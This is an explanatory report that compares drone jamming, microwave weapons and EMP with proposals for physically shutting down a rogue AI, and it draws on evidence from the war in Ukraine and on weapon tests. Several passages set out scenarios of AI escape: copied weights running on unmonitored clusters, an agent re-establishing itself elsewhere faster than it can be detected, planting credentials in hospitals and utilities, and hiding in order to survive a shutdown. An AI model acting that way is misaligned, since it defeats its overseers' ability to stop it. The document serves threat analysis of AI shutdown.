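# Drone Jamming and Microwave Weapons as a Precedent for Physically Shutting Down AI Systems

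## What jamming, microwave weapons and electromagnetic pulses act on

Jamming and high-power microwaves are two ways of stopping a drone, an aircraft with nobody on board. Jamming transmits radio noise so that a receiver can no longer make out the signal it needs. A high-power microwave weapon directs strong microwave energy at a target to disrupt or damage its electronics. The US Department of Defense has used counter-drone equipment abroad since at least 2014, according to *Counter-Drone Technologies* (2022), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019) counted 537 products for detecting or stopping drones, up from a dozen in a survey four years earlier. Some form of jamming came as standard in 259 of the 537.

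Writers on AI safety discuss similar measures against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of those responsible for it. Physical-layer shutdown means stopping a system through its power, connections, sensors or hardware, without relying on its software to carry out a command. The proposals range from switching off one data centre to shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists among last resorts for further research. Drone defence has been practised for more than a decade, but most of the AI proposals have not been put into practice. How much of the experience with drones applies to AI depends first on what each kind of system needs to run.

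### What a drone depends on

Military specialists speak of an unmanned aircraft *system* because the aircraft is of little use alone. *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components* (2021), from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, lists the aircraft, its sensors and weapons, the people who fly it, the control station, the data links, satellite navigation and the support equipment on the ground. A small hobby drone needs much less: propellers, a battery, a camera, and an operator, who may control it with an ordinary phone or tablet.

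The control link is the radio or cable connection through which an operator commands a drone and receives its video. Operators fly most of today's drones remotely, and Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, treat reliance on this link as a weakness defenders can exploit. Some drones use no radio link and instead follow a preprogrammed route or trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, as some Russian and Ukrainian attack drones now do.

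A drone uses satellite navigation (GPS or its Russian and Chinese counterparts) to find its position. The satellites' signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. JAPCC compares receiving one to viewing a light bulb from 10,000 miles away. The drone's antenna also has to accept signals from almost the whole sky, which exposes it to interference from any stronger transmitter nearby. More expensive drones carry a second means of navigation, such as a system that matches the terrain below to a stored map.

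Everything else the drone depends on is on board. A small flight computer reads the motion sensors and continually adjusts the speed of each motor, and a battery powers them all. A drone with four rotors has no wings to glide on, so it falls if the computer or battery fails in flight.

### Which weapon affects which part

An anti-drone rifle is a handheld jammer that fires no bullets, though many of these devices look like rifles, as Holland Michel notes. The Dronebuster, which the US Army and Air Force first acquired in 2017, disrupts a drone's communication signals. *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Gettinger, 2025) describes both the Dronebuster and a Navy jammer that a sailor carries as a backpack, which the Navy derived from equipment for blocking radio-controlled roadside bombs. Some jammers drown out the control link, others satellite navigation, and many do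 both. Two related techniques also act on what the drone receives. Spoofing feeds it a false signal, and dazzling blinds its camera with bright light.

Jamming does not harm the drone's battery, motors or computer, so what the drone does next depends on its programming. A drone that loses its control link will usually descend to the ground or fly back to its starting point, according to Holland Michel, and one that loses satellite navigation will usually hover, land or return. Engineers would call these responses attempts at a safe state, the condition a machine should enter when a part or connection fails, chosen in advance to do the least harm. Jamming is therefore a less purely physical method than it looks. It works without the drone obeying a command, but the usual result, a drone sitting harmlessly on the ground, depends on software written for that purpose, and different software would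 produce a different result.

A microwave weapon acts directly on a drone's electronics, whether or not the drone is receiving a signal. CBS News reported that such weapons can disrupt a target's power source, sensors and other electronics. *The Pentagon tests lasers and microwaves against drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a US Army prototype brought down all twelve drones in a swarm. The beam is wide, so one weapon can affect many drones at once, but it also affects everything else in the area, "whether friend or foe" (GAO, *Directed Energy Weapons*, 2023).

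An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a short, intense burst of electromagnetic energy that induces voltages in wires and circuits. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a high-altitude EMP, which covers a wide area. According to backup power guidance from CISA (2023), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, deliberate electromagnetic interference has effects similar to the early part of such a pulse, but over much smaller areas. CISA explains that cables, antennas and long lines pick up abnormally high voltages and carry them into the equipment they serve, and it considers standalone equipment with no long wires attached to be at generally low risk. The guidance is about buildings, not aircraft, but its reasoning suggests that a nuclear pulse would threaten the power grid, and a building full of cabled machines, more than it would a small battery-powered device with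 short wires.

Microwaves and electromagnetic pulses can upset electronics, causing a temporary malfunction that a restart can clear, or damage them permanently. CISA uses "upset" a little more loosely, for any interruption or degradation of service. GAO similarly distinguishes between directed-energy weapons temporarily degrading a drone's electronics and physically destroying the drone.

In flight, the distinction between temporary upset and permanent damage partly disappears. If a flight computer needs a few seconds to restart, the drone may crash first, even though the microwaves didn't damage its circuits. The trade journal Domestic Preparedness notes that for unmanned systems in general, losing control can amount to permanent damage, and in some cases the machinery destroys itself. A server in a rack can't fall, so the same upset might only make it restart, after which it could resume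 what it was doing. Microwaves are effective against drones partly because drones have to stay in the air, and any comparison with computers should allow for that.

### What an AI system depends on

The core of a modern AI system is its model weights, a file of numbers that can be copied like any other file. Developers produce the weights by training, a long computation that adjusts the numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Running the trained model to answer requests or act, which is called serving, takes far less computing. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that this matters for switching a model off, because many more places could run it than could have trained it, and those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot.

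A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips and supplies electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an operator can start more copies without repeating the training, but each copy still requires computation, memory, energy, communication and maintenance. An AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks through other software, also depends on stored memory, tools, and credentials such as passwords and access keys, most of which reach it over network connections. Robots and self-driving vehicles need sensors and motors as well, and are the AI systems most similar to drones.

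Several organisations usually control these things. The developer holds the weights, a cloud company or data-centre operator runs the machines, telecommunications firms carry the traffic and a utility supplies the power. In the simplest arrangement, the developer serves its own model and can stop it by ordinary means. A self-hosted model runs on hardware that its user controls and the developer cannot access. Self-hosting can be legal. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to turn off the adapted agent.

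| What the system needs | Remotely flown drone | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Battery on board | Mains electricity, often with backup on site; a battery in many robots |
| Computing | Small flight computer | Specialised chips, often in a data centre |
| Connection | Control link to the operator | Network links to users, tools and other machines |
| Sensing | Satellite navigation, camera, motion sensors | Incoming data; cameras and other sensors in robots and vehicles |
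| Movement | Motors and propellers | None for software; motors in robots and vehicles |
| Stored program | Flight software on the aircraft | Model weights, which can sit on many machines |
| Location | One place | Wherever a copy is running |

The two lists match fairly well down to the fifth row, which makes the comparison appealing, but they differ in the last two. Each drone is one object in one place, so a defender can at least try to count the drones in a swarm. A model is a file that can run in many places at once. Flight software is also a file, and a manufacturer may load it into thousands of aircraft, but it threatens nobody until an aircraft is overhead with a camera or a bomb, and the defender stops the aircraft. An AI system that does harm through networks needs only a computer, and if that computer is disabled, another may work just as well.

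This matters most once weights have left their developer's control. *The Closing Window* (2026) says the most capable models have small enough files that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a computer cluster that no authority monitors. Even if only a few people had received the weights, it would be extremely difficult to check that none of them had made further copies. Colgan and colleagues note a similar limit in their study of power cuts, which are unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

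Even when an AI system has been copied thousands of times, one intervention may stop all the copies that share a data centre, a network provider or a software flaw. A defender can seldom stop thousands of separate drones at once unless they are all within range.

### Five questions for any physical shutdown

The comparison yields five questions to ask of a proposed shutdown, whether its target is a drone or an AI system.

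Whether an attack reaches every drone depends on range and aim. To reach every running copy of an AI system, somebody must first find out which hardware the copies are running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as relatively straightforward, technically, while a system is confined to data centres, but leaves open whether shutdown is feasible at all once the system has spread across personal computers.

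Stopping a machine does not necessarily stop the harm. A jammed drone on a preprogrammed route may continue to its target. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself as it goes. Cutting power to its servers would halt the agent, but the credentials would still work for any person or other copy of the agent that held them.

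Disabling a drone leaves a safe state if the drone lands in an empty field, but not if it drops onto a crowd. Whether shutting down an AI system leaves a safe state depends on what the system was running. A chatbot that goes silent may inconvenience its users, but a vehicle that loses its computer at speed needs another way to stop.

GAO warned in 2022 that a strong jammer that works well at a remote military base could disrupt vital communications in a city or near an airport. Cutting power to a data centre likewise stops every customer's work, as well as the rogue system's. Limiting such harm requires identification, which establishes what a target is. Attribution is the separate task of establishing who is responsible for the target. It matters because that person, if the authorities can reach them, may be able to stop the system without a physical shutdown.

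People who depend on a network or a power supply will want it back after a shutdown, and a shutdown that is easy to reverse is easier to order on uncertain evidence. With AI, though, reversal may also bring back the system that the shutdown was meant to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers a case in which responders restore power but keep networks and consumer devices disconnected. This might contain a rogue AI, but one that survived would probably stay hidden, and responders who saw no sign of it could be tempted to reconnect the rest. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but it would delay the return of service until the new machines were available.

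## Does cutting the radio link stop a drone?

Jamming has brought down a large share of the radio-controlled drones in the war in Ukraine. It has also pushed both armies to build drones that jamming affects less or not at all. Most of the public evidence comes from this war, in which Russia and Ukraine have used drones and jammers on a far larger scale than in any earlier conflict.

Much of that evidence concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers whose pilot wears goggles showing the view from its camera. Most FPV drones carry an explosive charge and fly straight into their target. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas region in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. The design comes from racing toys. To save money, the Ukrainian versions he flew were built without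 a compass or satellite navigation, and they could not really hover. When jammed, they fell out of the sky instead of landing or flying home.

Jammers have become ordinary equipment. Justin Bronk writes in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025), published by the British defence research institute RUSI, that short-range jammers are ubiquitous on Russian vehicles and fighting positions, alongside nets, extra armour and padding. Ukrainian infantry often carry small portable jammers. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that jamming units had largely switched from large dedicated vehicles to scattered antennas and power units with parts that soldiers can replace quickly.

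### How many drones jamming stops

Watling and Reynolds reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (RUSI, February 2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. This is the most prominent failure rate, but it covers every cause, including bad weather, faulty parts and pilots' mistakes, so it does not show how much jamming contributed. Watling and Reynolds had visited Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025, and they present the work as field notes rather than an academic study.

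Jajcay's statistics separate jamming from the other causes. They cover his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025 in one of the most heavily contested sectors of the front.

| What happened to the drone | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| It hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| It hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | About 3% |
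| Interference from another drone ended the mission | At least 3% |
| Anything else, such as a flat battery or a collision with a tree | About 10% (the remainder) |

If the categories do not overlap, 47 of every 100 drones that took off never reached their target, and enemy jamming accounted for 31 of those 47, or about two-thirds.

The true effect could be smaller or larger. Commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly running, which raised the 31 per cent figure. But the table leaves out missions the team refused because of weather, technical faults or interference. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 43 per cent to between 20 and 30. A jammer that keeps a drone on the ground protects its target as well as one that causes a crash, but no aircraft is recorded as lost.

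This was one team flying cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios, and no comparable public count seems to exist for either army as a whole. But Jajcay's overall judgement is that FPV flights in the area became effectively impossible once jammers were available and switched on.

Russia's Shahed attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres, and the early ones steered by satellite navigation with no pilot in contact, so jammers had to disrupt that navigation. Ukraine's air force reported shooting down 78 of the 105 Shahed-type drones Russia launched on 2 October 2024, and listed another 23, or 22 per cent of the total, as "lost" to electronic interference. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports a count by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, in which that share rose to 45 per cent over two months. The numbers come from one of the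 combatants and include cheap decoys, which may be easier to divert than the attack drones.

Russia improved the Shahed's navigation equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) credits new antennas with helping the drones withstand Ukrainian interference. Newer Shaheds also carry cameras and modems that let an operator correct their course in flight. This makes them more accurate, but it also gives defenders a control link to try to jam, which earlier Shaheds did not have.

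### Radio links that are harder to jam

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's 2026 study for the Australian Army Research Centre, gives the fullest account of how small drones changed. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers, drone manufacturers, and Australian officials and specialists. They spoke anonymously, and some of them build the equipment they described. The interviews are good evidence of which changes took place and in what order, but they contain no count of how often each change defeated a jammer.

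Drone makers began by using more of the radio spectrum. In 2023 most FPV drones used two main bands, but by 2025 they used a much wider range. A jammer covers only the bands it was designed for, so defenders needed many more jammers for the same protection. Molloy found persistent gaps in jamming coverage along the front in 2026.

Many pilots also switched from analogue to digital radio. Anyone with a suitable receiver could watch an analogue drone's video and see where it was heading, which gave the people below some warning. A digital link can hide the video from them. It can also keep changing frequency in a pattern shared by the transmitter and receiver, so noise on any one frequency disrupts only a little of the signal. These links were still rare on the FPV drones that Jajcay saw, partly because manufacturers wanted to keep costs down.

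Hills, buildings and distance can break a radio link even without jamming, so a second drone hovers between the operator and the first drone to relay the signal. According to one of Molloy's interviewees, the second drone needs its own crew. Some Russian drones use Ukraine's commercial mobile phone networks instead. Switching off a network to stop them would also cut off its civilian customers.

All these drones still depend on radio, so a jammer that covers the right bands at close enough range can work. The changes mean that jamming them takes more equipment and causes more disruption to other users.

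### A cable instead of a radio

On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian FPV drones controlled through an optical fibre, so there was no radio signal to jam. According to Molloy, Ukrainians had copied the method within a week. One manufacturer told her that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The technology spread later, once jamming had made ordinary drones unreliable and factories could supply long spools of fibre more cheaply.

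The range of fibre-optic drones grew quickly. In January 2026 a typical fibre-optic FPV drone flew 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later cases of 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia reportedly extended some to 65. The cable also keeps the drone connected inside buildings and basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal.

Russia first used fibre-optic drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region, according to Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. The Ukrainians depended on a single supply road. Over seven months they lost 25 per cent more vehicles than the Russians, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers, and in March 2025 they withdrew. Sutea does not credit the drones alone, and a force with only one road would have been vulnerable to other weapons too. He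 located the strikes from videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish. Still, the drones hit vehicles where jamming could not protect them.

The fibre has considerable drawbacks:

- **Weight.** A spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives and makes the drone less agile.
- **Handling.** The line can snag on branches or tangle if the drone doubles back. In wooded parts of Kursk, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Several pilots told Jajcay that they actively resisted using them.
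- **Price.** In 2025, by Jajcay's estimate, a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.
- **Manufacture.** One kink or an uneven winding can ruin a spool. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* describes crews driving under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective, and power cuts that spoiled whole batches in the factory.

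Cable prices have risen since then. Chinese telecoms fibre went from 16 yuan per kilometre in early 2025 to 40 yuan in January 2026, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. At the later price, the raw fibre for a 20-kilometre flight costs nearly $120. A whole sortie with a radio-controlled drone had cost Jajcay's team about $500. The Insider also reports that Russia's only optical-fibre plant stopped work after Ukrainian air attacks in spring 2025, which left the country dependent on China. So much discarded fibre lies across the fields that it can wrap around a vehicle's wheels and stop it.

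Estimates of how many drones now use fibre differ widely. In January 2026 the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Melnyk told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the line of contact. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports an estimate of 60 per cent from the research group Frontelligence Insight, but only for Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors. Both can be true if Russia concentrates its fibre-optic drones where the fighting matters most to it. A jammer might then work against most drones along the front but fail against most of those attacking a particular town.

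Defenders have to rely on physical means such as nets and guns to stop fibre-optic drones, and developers of microwave weapons have started testing their weapons against these drones too.

### Onboard guidance for the final approach

Other designs still use a radio link but need it for less of the flight. In terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software on the drone steers it over the last stretch, even if jamming breaks the control link. Molloy lists terminal guidance among the upgrades to FPV drones made in response to jamming.

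This function, known as pixel lock, has worked less well than its makers hoped. A Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use it if they could keep the video link, because in most cases it led to "a massive reduction in effectiveness". It helps mainly against targets with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones. Russian and Ukrainian units also fly larger one-way drones that navigate by themselves the whole way. The Ukrainian units in Watling's study considered these easy to intercept and rarely successful, though a force with many of them can still use them to wear down air defences.

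These are judgements from 2025 about technology that is changing quickly, but they show that the control link was useful in practice because it let a person recognise targets and correct mistakes. A drone that no longer needs the link may be less accurate, and its own pilot may be unable to call it back. If a civilian vehicle pulls in front of the target after the software has locked on, a pilot whose link is jammed cannot turn the drone away. Successful jamming of ordinary drones therefore gives the enemy a reason to send drones that are harder for anyone to stop, including the people who launched them.

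### Mesh radio networks

Fibre is too short for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. For these, Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others, so a drone that loses direct contact with its operator can still communicate through its neighbours. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) cites a Russian blogger who dated the first wide use of these networks on Shaheds to October 2025. It also cites Beskrestnov's assessment that a group of networked Shaheds struck a bus carrying miners on 1 February 2026. The attack killed at least 12 people.

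Mesh radio can still be jammed. Euromaidan Press says a defender has to jam every drone in the network. The Ukrainian expert quoted by the Institute for the Study of War says only that the many alternative routes make the signal harder to jam. The expert's claim is more plausible, since a drone with only one neighbour in range could still lose contact if that neighbour did.

To keep a mesh connected, Russia also has to fly many suitably equipped drones at once, and it does not fit the modems to every type. Euromaidan Press reports that the modems come from a Chinese company and most of the fibre from Chinese suppliers. Frontelligence Insight therefore recommends sanctions on the whole supply chain, which would target production of the equipment rather than drones in flight.

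### Whether jamming is still worth the trouble

Cutting a radio link stops only a machine that needs it, and each success gives the other side a reason to stop relying on it. According to Euromaidan Press, Russian developers were responding to jamming and other defences that had blunted the drones of 2022 and 2023. Jamming was probably not the only reason to adopt fibre-optic cables and mesh networks. Fibre also gives a clearer picture, and mesh networks extend a drone's range, so both would have had some appeal without jamming. But armies accepted the weight, expense and tangled cables mainly because radio had become so unreliable.

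A defender of jamming could reply that forcing the enemy to switch to fibre-optic drones is a benefit in itself. Each one carries a smaller charge than a radio drone, and if it costs twice as much, the same budget buys half as many. If Melnyk's estimate is right, most drones along the front still used radio at the start of 2026. Watling found that jamming could effectively close an area to radio-controlled FPV drones. Ukrainian assault units in his study used it heavily just before and during an attack, when even a short interruption might save lives. Molloy describes ground robots that carry jammers to protect the wounded soldiers they evacuate. For purposes like these, a jammer doesn't have to work against every drone or keep working for years.

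That reply is partly right, but the benefit of jamming has limits. Bronk wrote in 2025 that only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reached their targets in most cases, yet they were the main cause of Russian losses in men and vehicles. Ukraine was launching so many drones that many hit their targets despite the high failure rate. Jamming also disrupts the side that uses it. Jajcay's team sometimes could not fly its drones for hours while Ukrainian jammers were running, and soldiers who heard a drone would often switch on a portable jammer without checking whose drone it was. Watling says that failing to coordinate jamming with other units inevitably harms friendly forces and can cause whole operations to fail.

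Whether cutting an AI system's connection stops it depends on where the model runs. An agent that sends every request to a model on its developer's servers depends on its link, like a radio-controlled drone, and will stop when the link is cut. A self-hosted model can keep computing after someone cuts the cable, but it can no longer reach anything outside. Experience with drones suggests checking which arrangement applies before relying on the cut, and checking again later, because the system may have stopped needing the link.

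Operators can also lose a link when the company providing it withdraws service. In late 2025 Russian units began attaching terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX, to cheap attack drones. The connection resisted Ukrainian jamming and let pilots hit moving vehicles much farther behind the front, up to about 100 kilometres away. On 1 February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX restricted the terminals operating there. Ukraine registered approved terminals so its own forces could keep their service. On 5 February the defence minister announced that the first batch of approved terminals was working and the Russian ones were not.

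This worked where jamming had failed because SpaceX controlled something the drones needed and their operators could not quickly replace. It is also closer than jamming to the most ordinary way of stopping an AI system, which is having a developer or cloud company close the account. The early results were good, though the reports came largely from Ukrainian officers in the first three weeks. One brigade's spokesperson reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights, and a leading Russian drone unit stopped giving the locations of its strikes.

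A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute for Starlink. Meanwhile, Russia kept flying Shahed drones, controlling them through mesh networks. On the southern front, a military spokesperson reported fewer FPV drone strikes but more attacks with glide bombs, which aircraft drop from a distance and which never needed Starlink.

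## Does microwave energy stop drones that jamming cannot?

Microwave energy can stop drones that jamming cannot, at least in demonstrations. Weapons from the American company Epirus brought down all 74 drones in three publicised tests between August 2025 and June 2026, including one whose pilot controlled it through an optical fibre. But Epirus supplied most of those numbers, and there seems to be no public record of a microwave weapon stopping a hostile drone in combat.

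Fibre-optic drones and drones on preprogrammed routes have no radio control link for a jammer to block, but they still carry a flight computer, motion sensors and the circuits that drive the motors. These parts pass small electrical signals to one another, and strong microwaves induce extra voltages in the wiring that carries those signals. The computer may then misread a sensor, send a motor the wrong command or stop, causing the drone to fall.

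Lasers can also stop drones that have no radio link to jam, but a laser has to burn through one aircraft at a time. Lasers have a longer range than microwave weapons, according to Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously*.

The state of the electronics afterwards is less clear. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025*, the beam can "disrupt, disable or destroy" a drone, which covers both temporary malfunction and permanent damage. Scoles writes in one place that microwaves disrupted the drones' electronics and in another that they "essentially fry them". The published results count the drones that fell, but not how many would have worked again after a restart. This matters little for air defense, but anyone hoping to stop a computer on the ground would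 need to know whether it could be restarted.

### The three demonstrations

Epirus makes Leonidas, a family of microwave weapons with stationary, vehicle-mounted and airborne versions. In August 2025 the company invited US officials and representatives of nine allied countries to Camp Atterbury, a National Guard base in Indiana. Epirus (2025) reported that Leonidas disabled 61 of 61 drones there in five flight scenarios:

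1. Two groups of three drones flew in from opposite directions, and the operators disabled one group and then the other.
2. Two drones flew close together. A member of the audience picked one, which fell while its neighbour kept flying. The operators then disabled the neighbour.
3. A single drone came down inside a safety zone that the operators had marked out in advance.
4. Three drones at different distances fell at the same time.
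5. A swarm of 49 drones, of two types, fell after one pulse.

Reporters from the news outlet Axios, the only journalists present according to Militarnyi's *Leonidas*, supported the company's account of the last result, reporting that all 49 drones dropped almost at once. GAO had warned that a microwave beam affects everything in its path, but in the second scenario Epirus showed that its operators could spare one of two neighbouring drones, at least on a test range where the organisers controlled both aircraft.

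The 61 successes Epirus describes came from about seven engagements, so they are weaker evidence than 61 independent trials would be. A pulse strong enough to stop one drone is probably strong enough to stop an identical drone beside it in the same beam. A weapon that failed in one engagement out of five would still have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding in all seven. If each of the 61 drones had been an independent trial with the same failure rate, the chance of stopping them all would have been about one in a million.

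The company also describes the event as "optimized for in-person viewing". The organisers chose the drones and their routes, and the operators knew that an attack was coming. But Epirus was showing its first-generation weapon from 2022, and it expects a version unveiled in July 2025 to have more than double the range.

The December 2025 test is the most relevant to the limits of jamming. Chomsky's *Epirus tests high-power microwave system against fibre-optic guided drones* describes a company video in which a vehicle-mounted Leonidas disables a fibre-optic drone at a US government site. It was the first known case of electromagnetic interference defeating such a drone. The physics would predict this result, because the weapon doesn't act on the control link, so a single success is more convincing than it would otherwise be. However, Chomsky does not give the distance or the number of attempts.

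The microwave weapon also does not help defenders find the drone. Chomsky quotes a US Army analysis from August 2025 that called fibre-optic drones "extremely difficult to detect and target". Many defenders find drones by picking up their radio signals. Fibre-optic drones transmit none, so these defenders have to find them some other way before they can point a microwave weapon at them.

The third demonstration took place on 23 June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in front of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Army prototype, a version of Leonidas, brought down 12 of 12 drones. This time a journalist, Scoles, reported the number, but the event was still a display for a senior visitor. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* lists a second microwave weapon, a variant of Raytheon's Coyote interceptor, but gives no result for it. A senior Pentagon official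 told Laser Wars that the day had "affirmed the ability of directed energy systems, particularly high-energy lasers".

### What the Army learned from its own trials

Government testers have also run trials but have published much less about the results. A Pentagon counter-drone office compared microwave weapons from Epirus, Leonardo DRS and Raytheon at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, apparently in 2022. The head of the test team said afterwards that the companies had "varying degrees of success", according to Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems*. That is vague, but it indicates that some of the weapons performed worse than others, which no manufacturer's announcement does.

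In April 2024 the Army spent a month testing its first four Leonidas prototypes against single drones and swarms flying increasingly complex patterns. Soldiers from the unit due to receive the weapons took part. According to the trade site Defence Industries, the data would go into a report by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which would be the nearest thing to an independent evaluation. The Army does not appear to have released that report. The public heard about the outcome from Epirus, which said the trials had validated the weapon's effectiveness, according to Defense Daily.

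A year later, soldiers fired the weapon at a drone swarm in the Philippines during Balikatan, an annual exercise with the Philippine armed forces. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called this the weapon's first test in a tropical environment. After the Camp Atterbury event, Army Recognition reported that an Army prototyping office was still assessing the results.

The Army's purchases are informative because it has seen data that the public hasn't. It awarded Epirus $66.1 million for four prototypes in January 2023 and later ordered two more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability System* (2026), updated on 18 November, the Army plans no further purchases, and it now appears that it will give up the weapon without issuing it to ordinary units. Meanwhile, for fiscal year 2027, the Army requested $1.6 billion for the missile launcher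 in the same programme, about twice its request for the year before.

The Army had the best access to the test data, so its decision to stop after buying six of these microwave weapons is some evidence against them, but it does not show that they failed. The Congressional Research Service treats the Army's reasons as an open question that Congress could ask about. The Army also dropped the laser from the same programme, reportedly to build on the Navy's work instead, and it has not given up on microwaves. Rozouvan reports in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* that the Army was testing a microwave weapon of its own, called Honey Badger. The reasons may also be institutional, since GAO found in April 2023 that the Pentagon was struggling to turn directed-energy prototypes of all kinds into regular purchasing programmes.

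The Army also wanted the weapon only for a narrow job, which was short-range protection of fixed or rarely moved sites against swarms of small drones. Small here means about 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or less, and a Shahed weighs several times that.

Other manufacturers are trying to make microwave weapons more mobile. In March 2026, ThinKom demonstrated one on a truck during a US Army experiment, according to Army Recognition. Lockheed Martin's MORFIUS X-Rotor, a reusable interceptor, could make up for short range by flying its microwave weapon to the drones. The company plans more testing and claims that the interceptor can disable more than 50 drones in one mission, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough*.

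### An enemy that adapts

In the published tests of Epirus's microwave weapon, Leonidas, no adversary was trying to counter it. None of the accounts mentions a hardened target, meaning one whose builders had protected its electronics against this kind of attack. Epirus calls the two drone types in its swarm of 49 "threat representative", but they represent today's drones, which nobody has yet had a reason to protect against microwaves.

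Jamming would probably have looked almost as good at the same stage. Jajcay thought flying ordinary FPV drones near a working jammer was effectively impossible, and a demonstration against only those drones might well have stopped every one. The disappointing results came after Russia and Ukraine changed their drones' radios and then began replacing them with cable, and microwave weapons haven't faced similar changes.

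Drone makers might find it harder to adapt to microwave weapons than to jamming. They could replace the radio link with a cable or a stored route, but these drones can't fly without electronics. Makers would have to protect the electronics, which adds weight and cost. Small drones can carry little extra weight, which favours the defender. However, both armies in Ukraine accepted cable spools weighing more than a kilogram when jamming left them no better choice. Public test results don't show how much protection would be enough, or whether a cheap drone could carry it.

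### Cost per shot and the year-long pilot

Much of the case for microwaves and lasers is that they cost less to fire than missiles. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that a low-cost shot is "better than us firing a $2 million missile" at an inexpensive drone. A microwave weapon also needs no ammunition, so it can keep firing as long as it has power and doesn't break down.

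These comparisons usually leave out the price of the weapon. AeroVironment, which makes the LOCUST laser, says a shot costs less than $5 and a basic unit roughly $8 million, according to the Huntsville Business Journal (2026). Microwave weapons may cost more. Rozouvan reports a $43.55 million Army contract for two second-generation Leonidas systems, or nearly $22 million each, although the contract may cover more than the hardware. Spreading the purchase price over the shots fired would raise the cost of each one far above $5.

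| Shots fired over the weapon's life | Purchase price per shot, $8 million laser | Purchase price per shot, $22 million microwave weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $800,000 | $2.2 million |
| 100 | $80,000 | $220,000 |
| 1,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 |
| 10,000 | $800 | $2,200 |

On these figures, and ignoring running costs, the laser becomes cheaper than $2 million missiles after four shots and the microwave weapon after eleven. If the alternative is a cheap interceptor or a gun, either weapon has to fire far more often to be worth buying, and one at a quiet base may hardly ever fire. The table understates the microwave weapon's value because a single pulse can bring down many drones. It also leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. AeroVironment's own example is a $50,000 drone that destroys a $30 million aircraft.

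Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, has similar doubts. He told reporters in August 2026 that he was sceptical of looking at cost per shot alone, and gave the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). Ross wants to know the "fully burdened cost", meaning everything the military pays to own and operate the weapon (Munoz, *C-UAS task force begins directed energy pilot programme*). Manufacturers reply that prices will fall once orders grow, and some officials agree. One told DefenseScoop (2026) in September that the cost per system is still high "because we're not scaling the systems".

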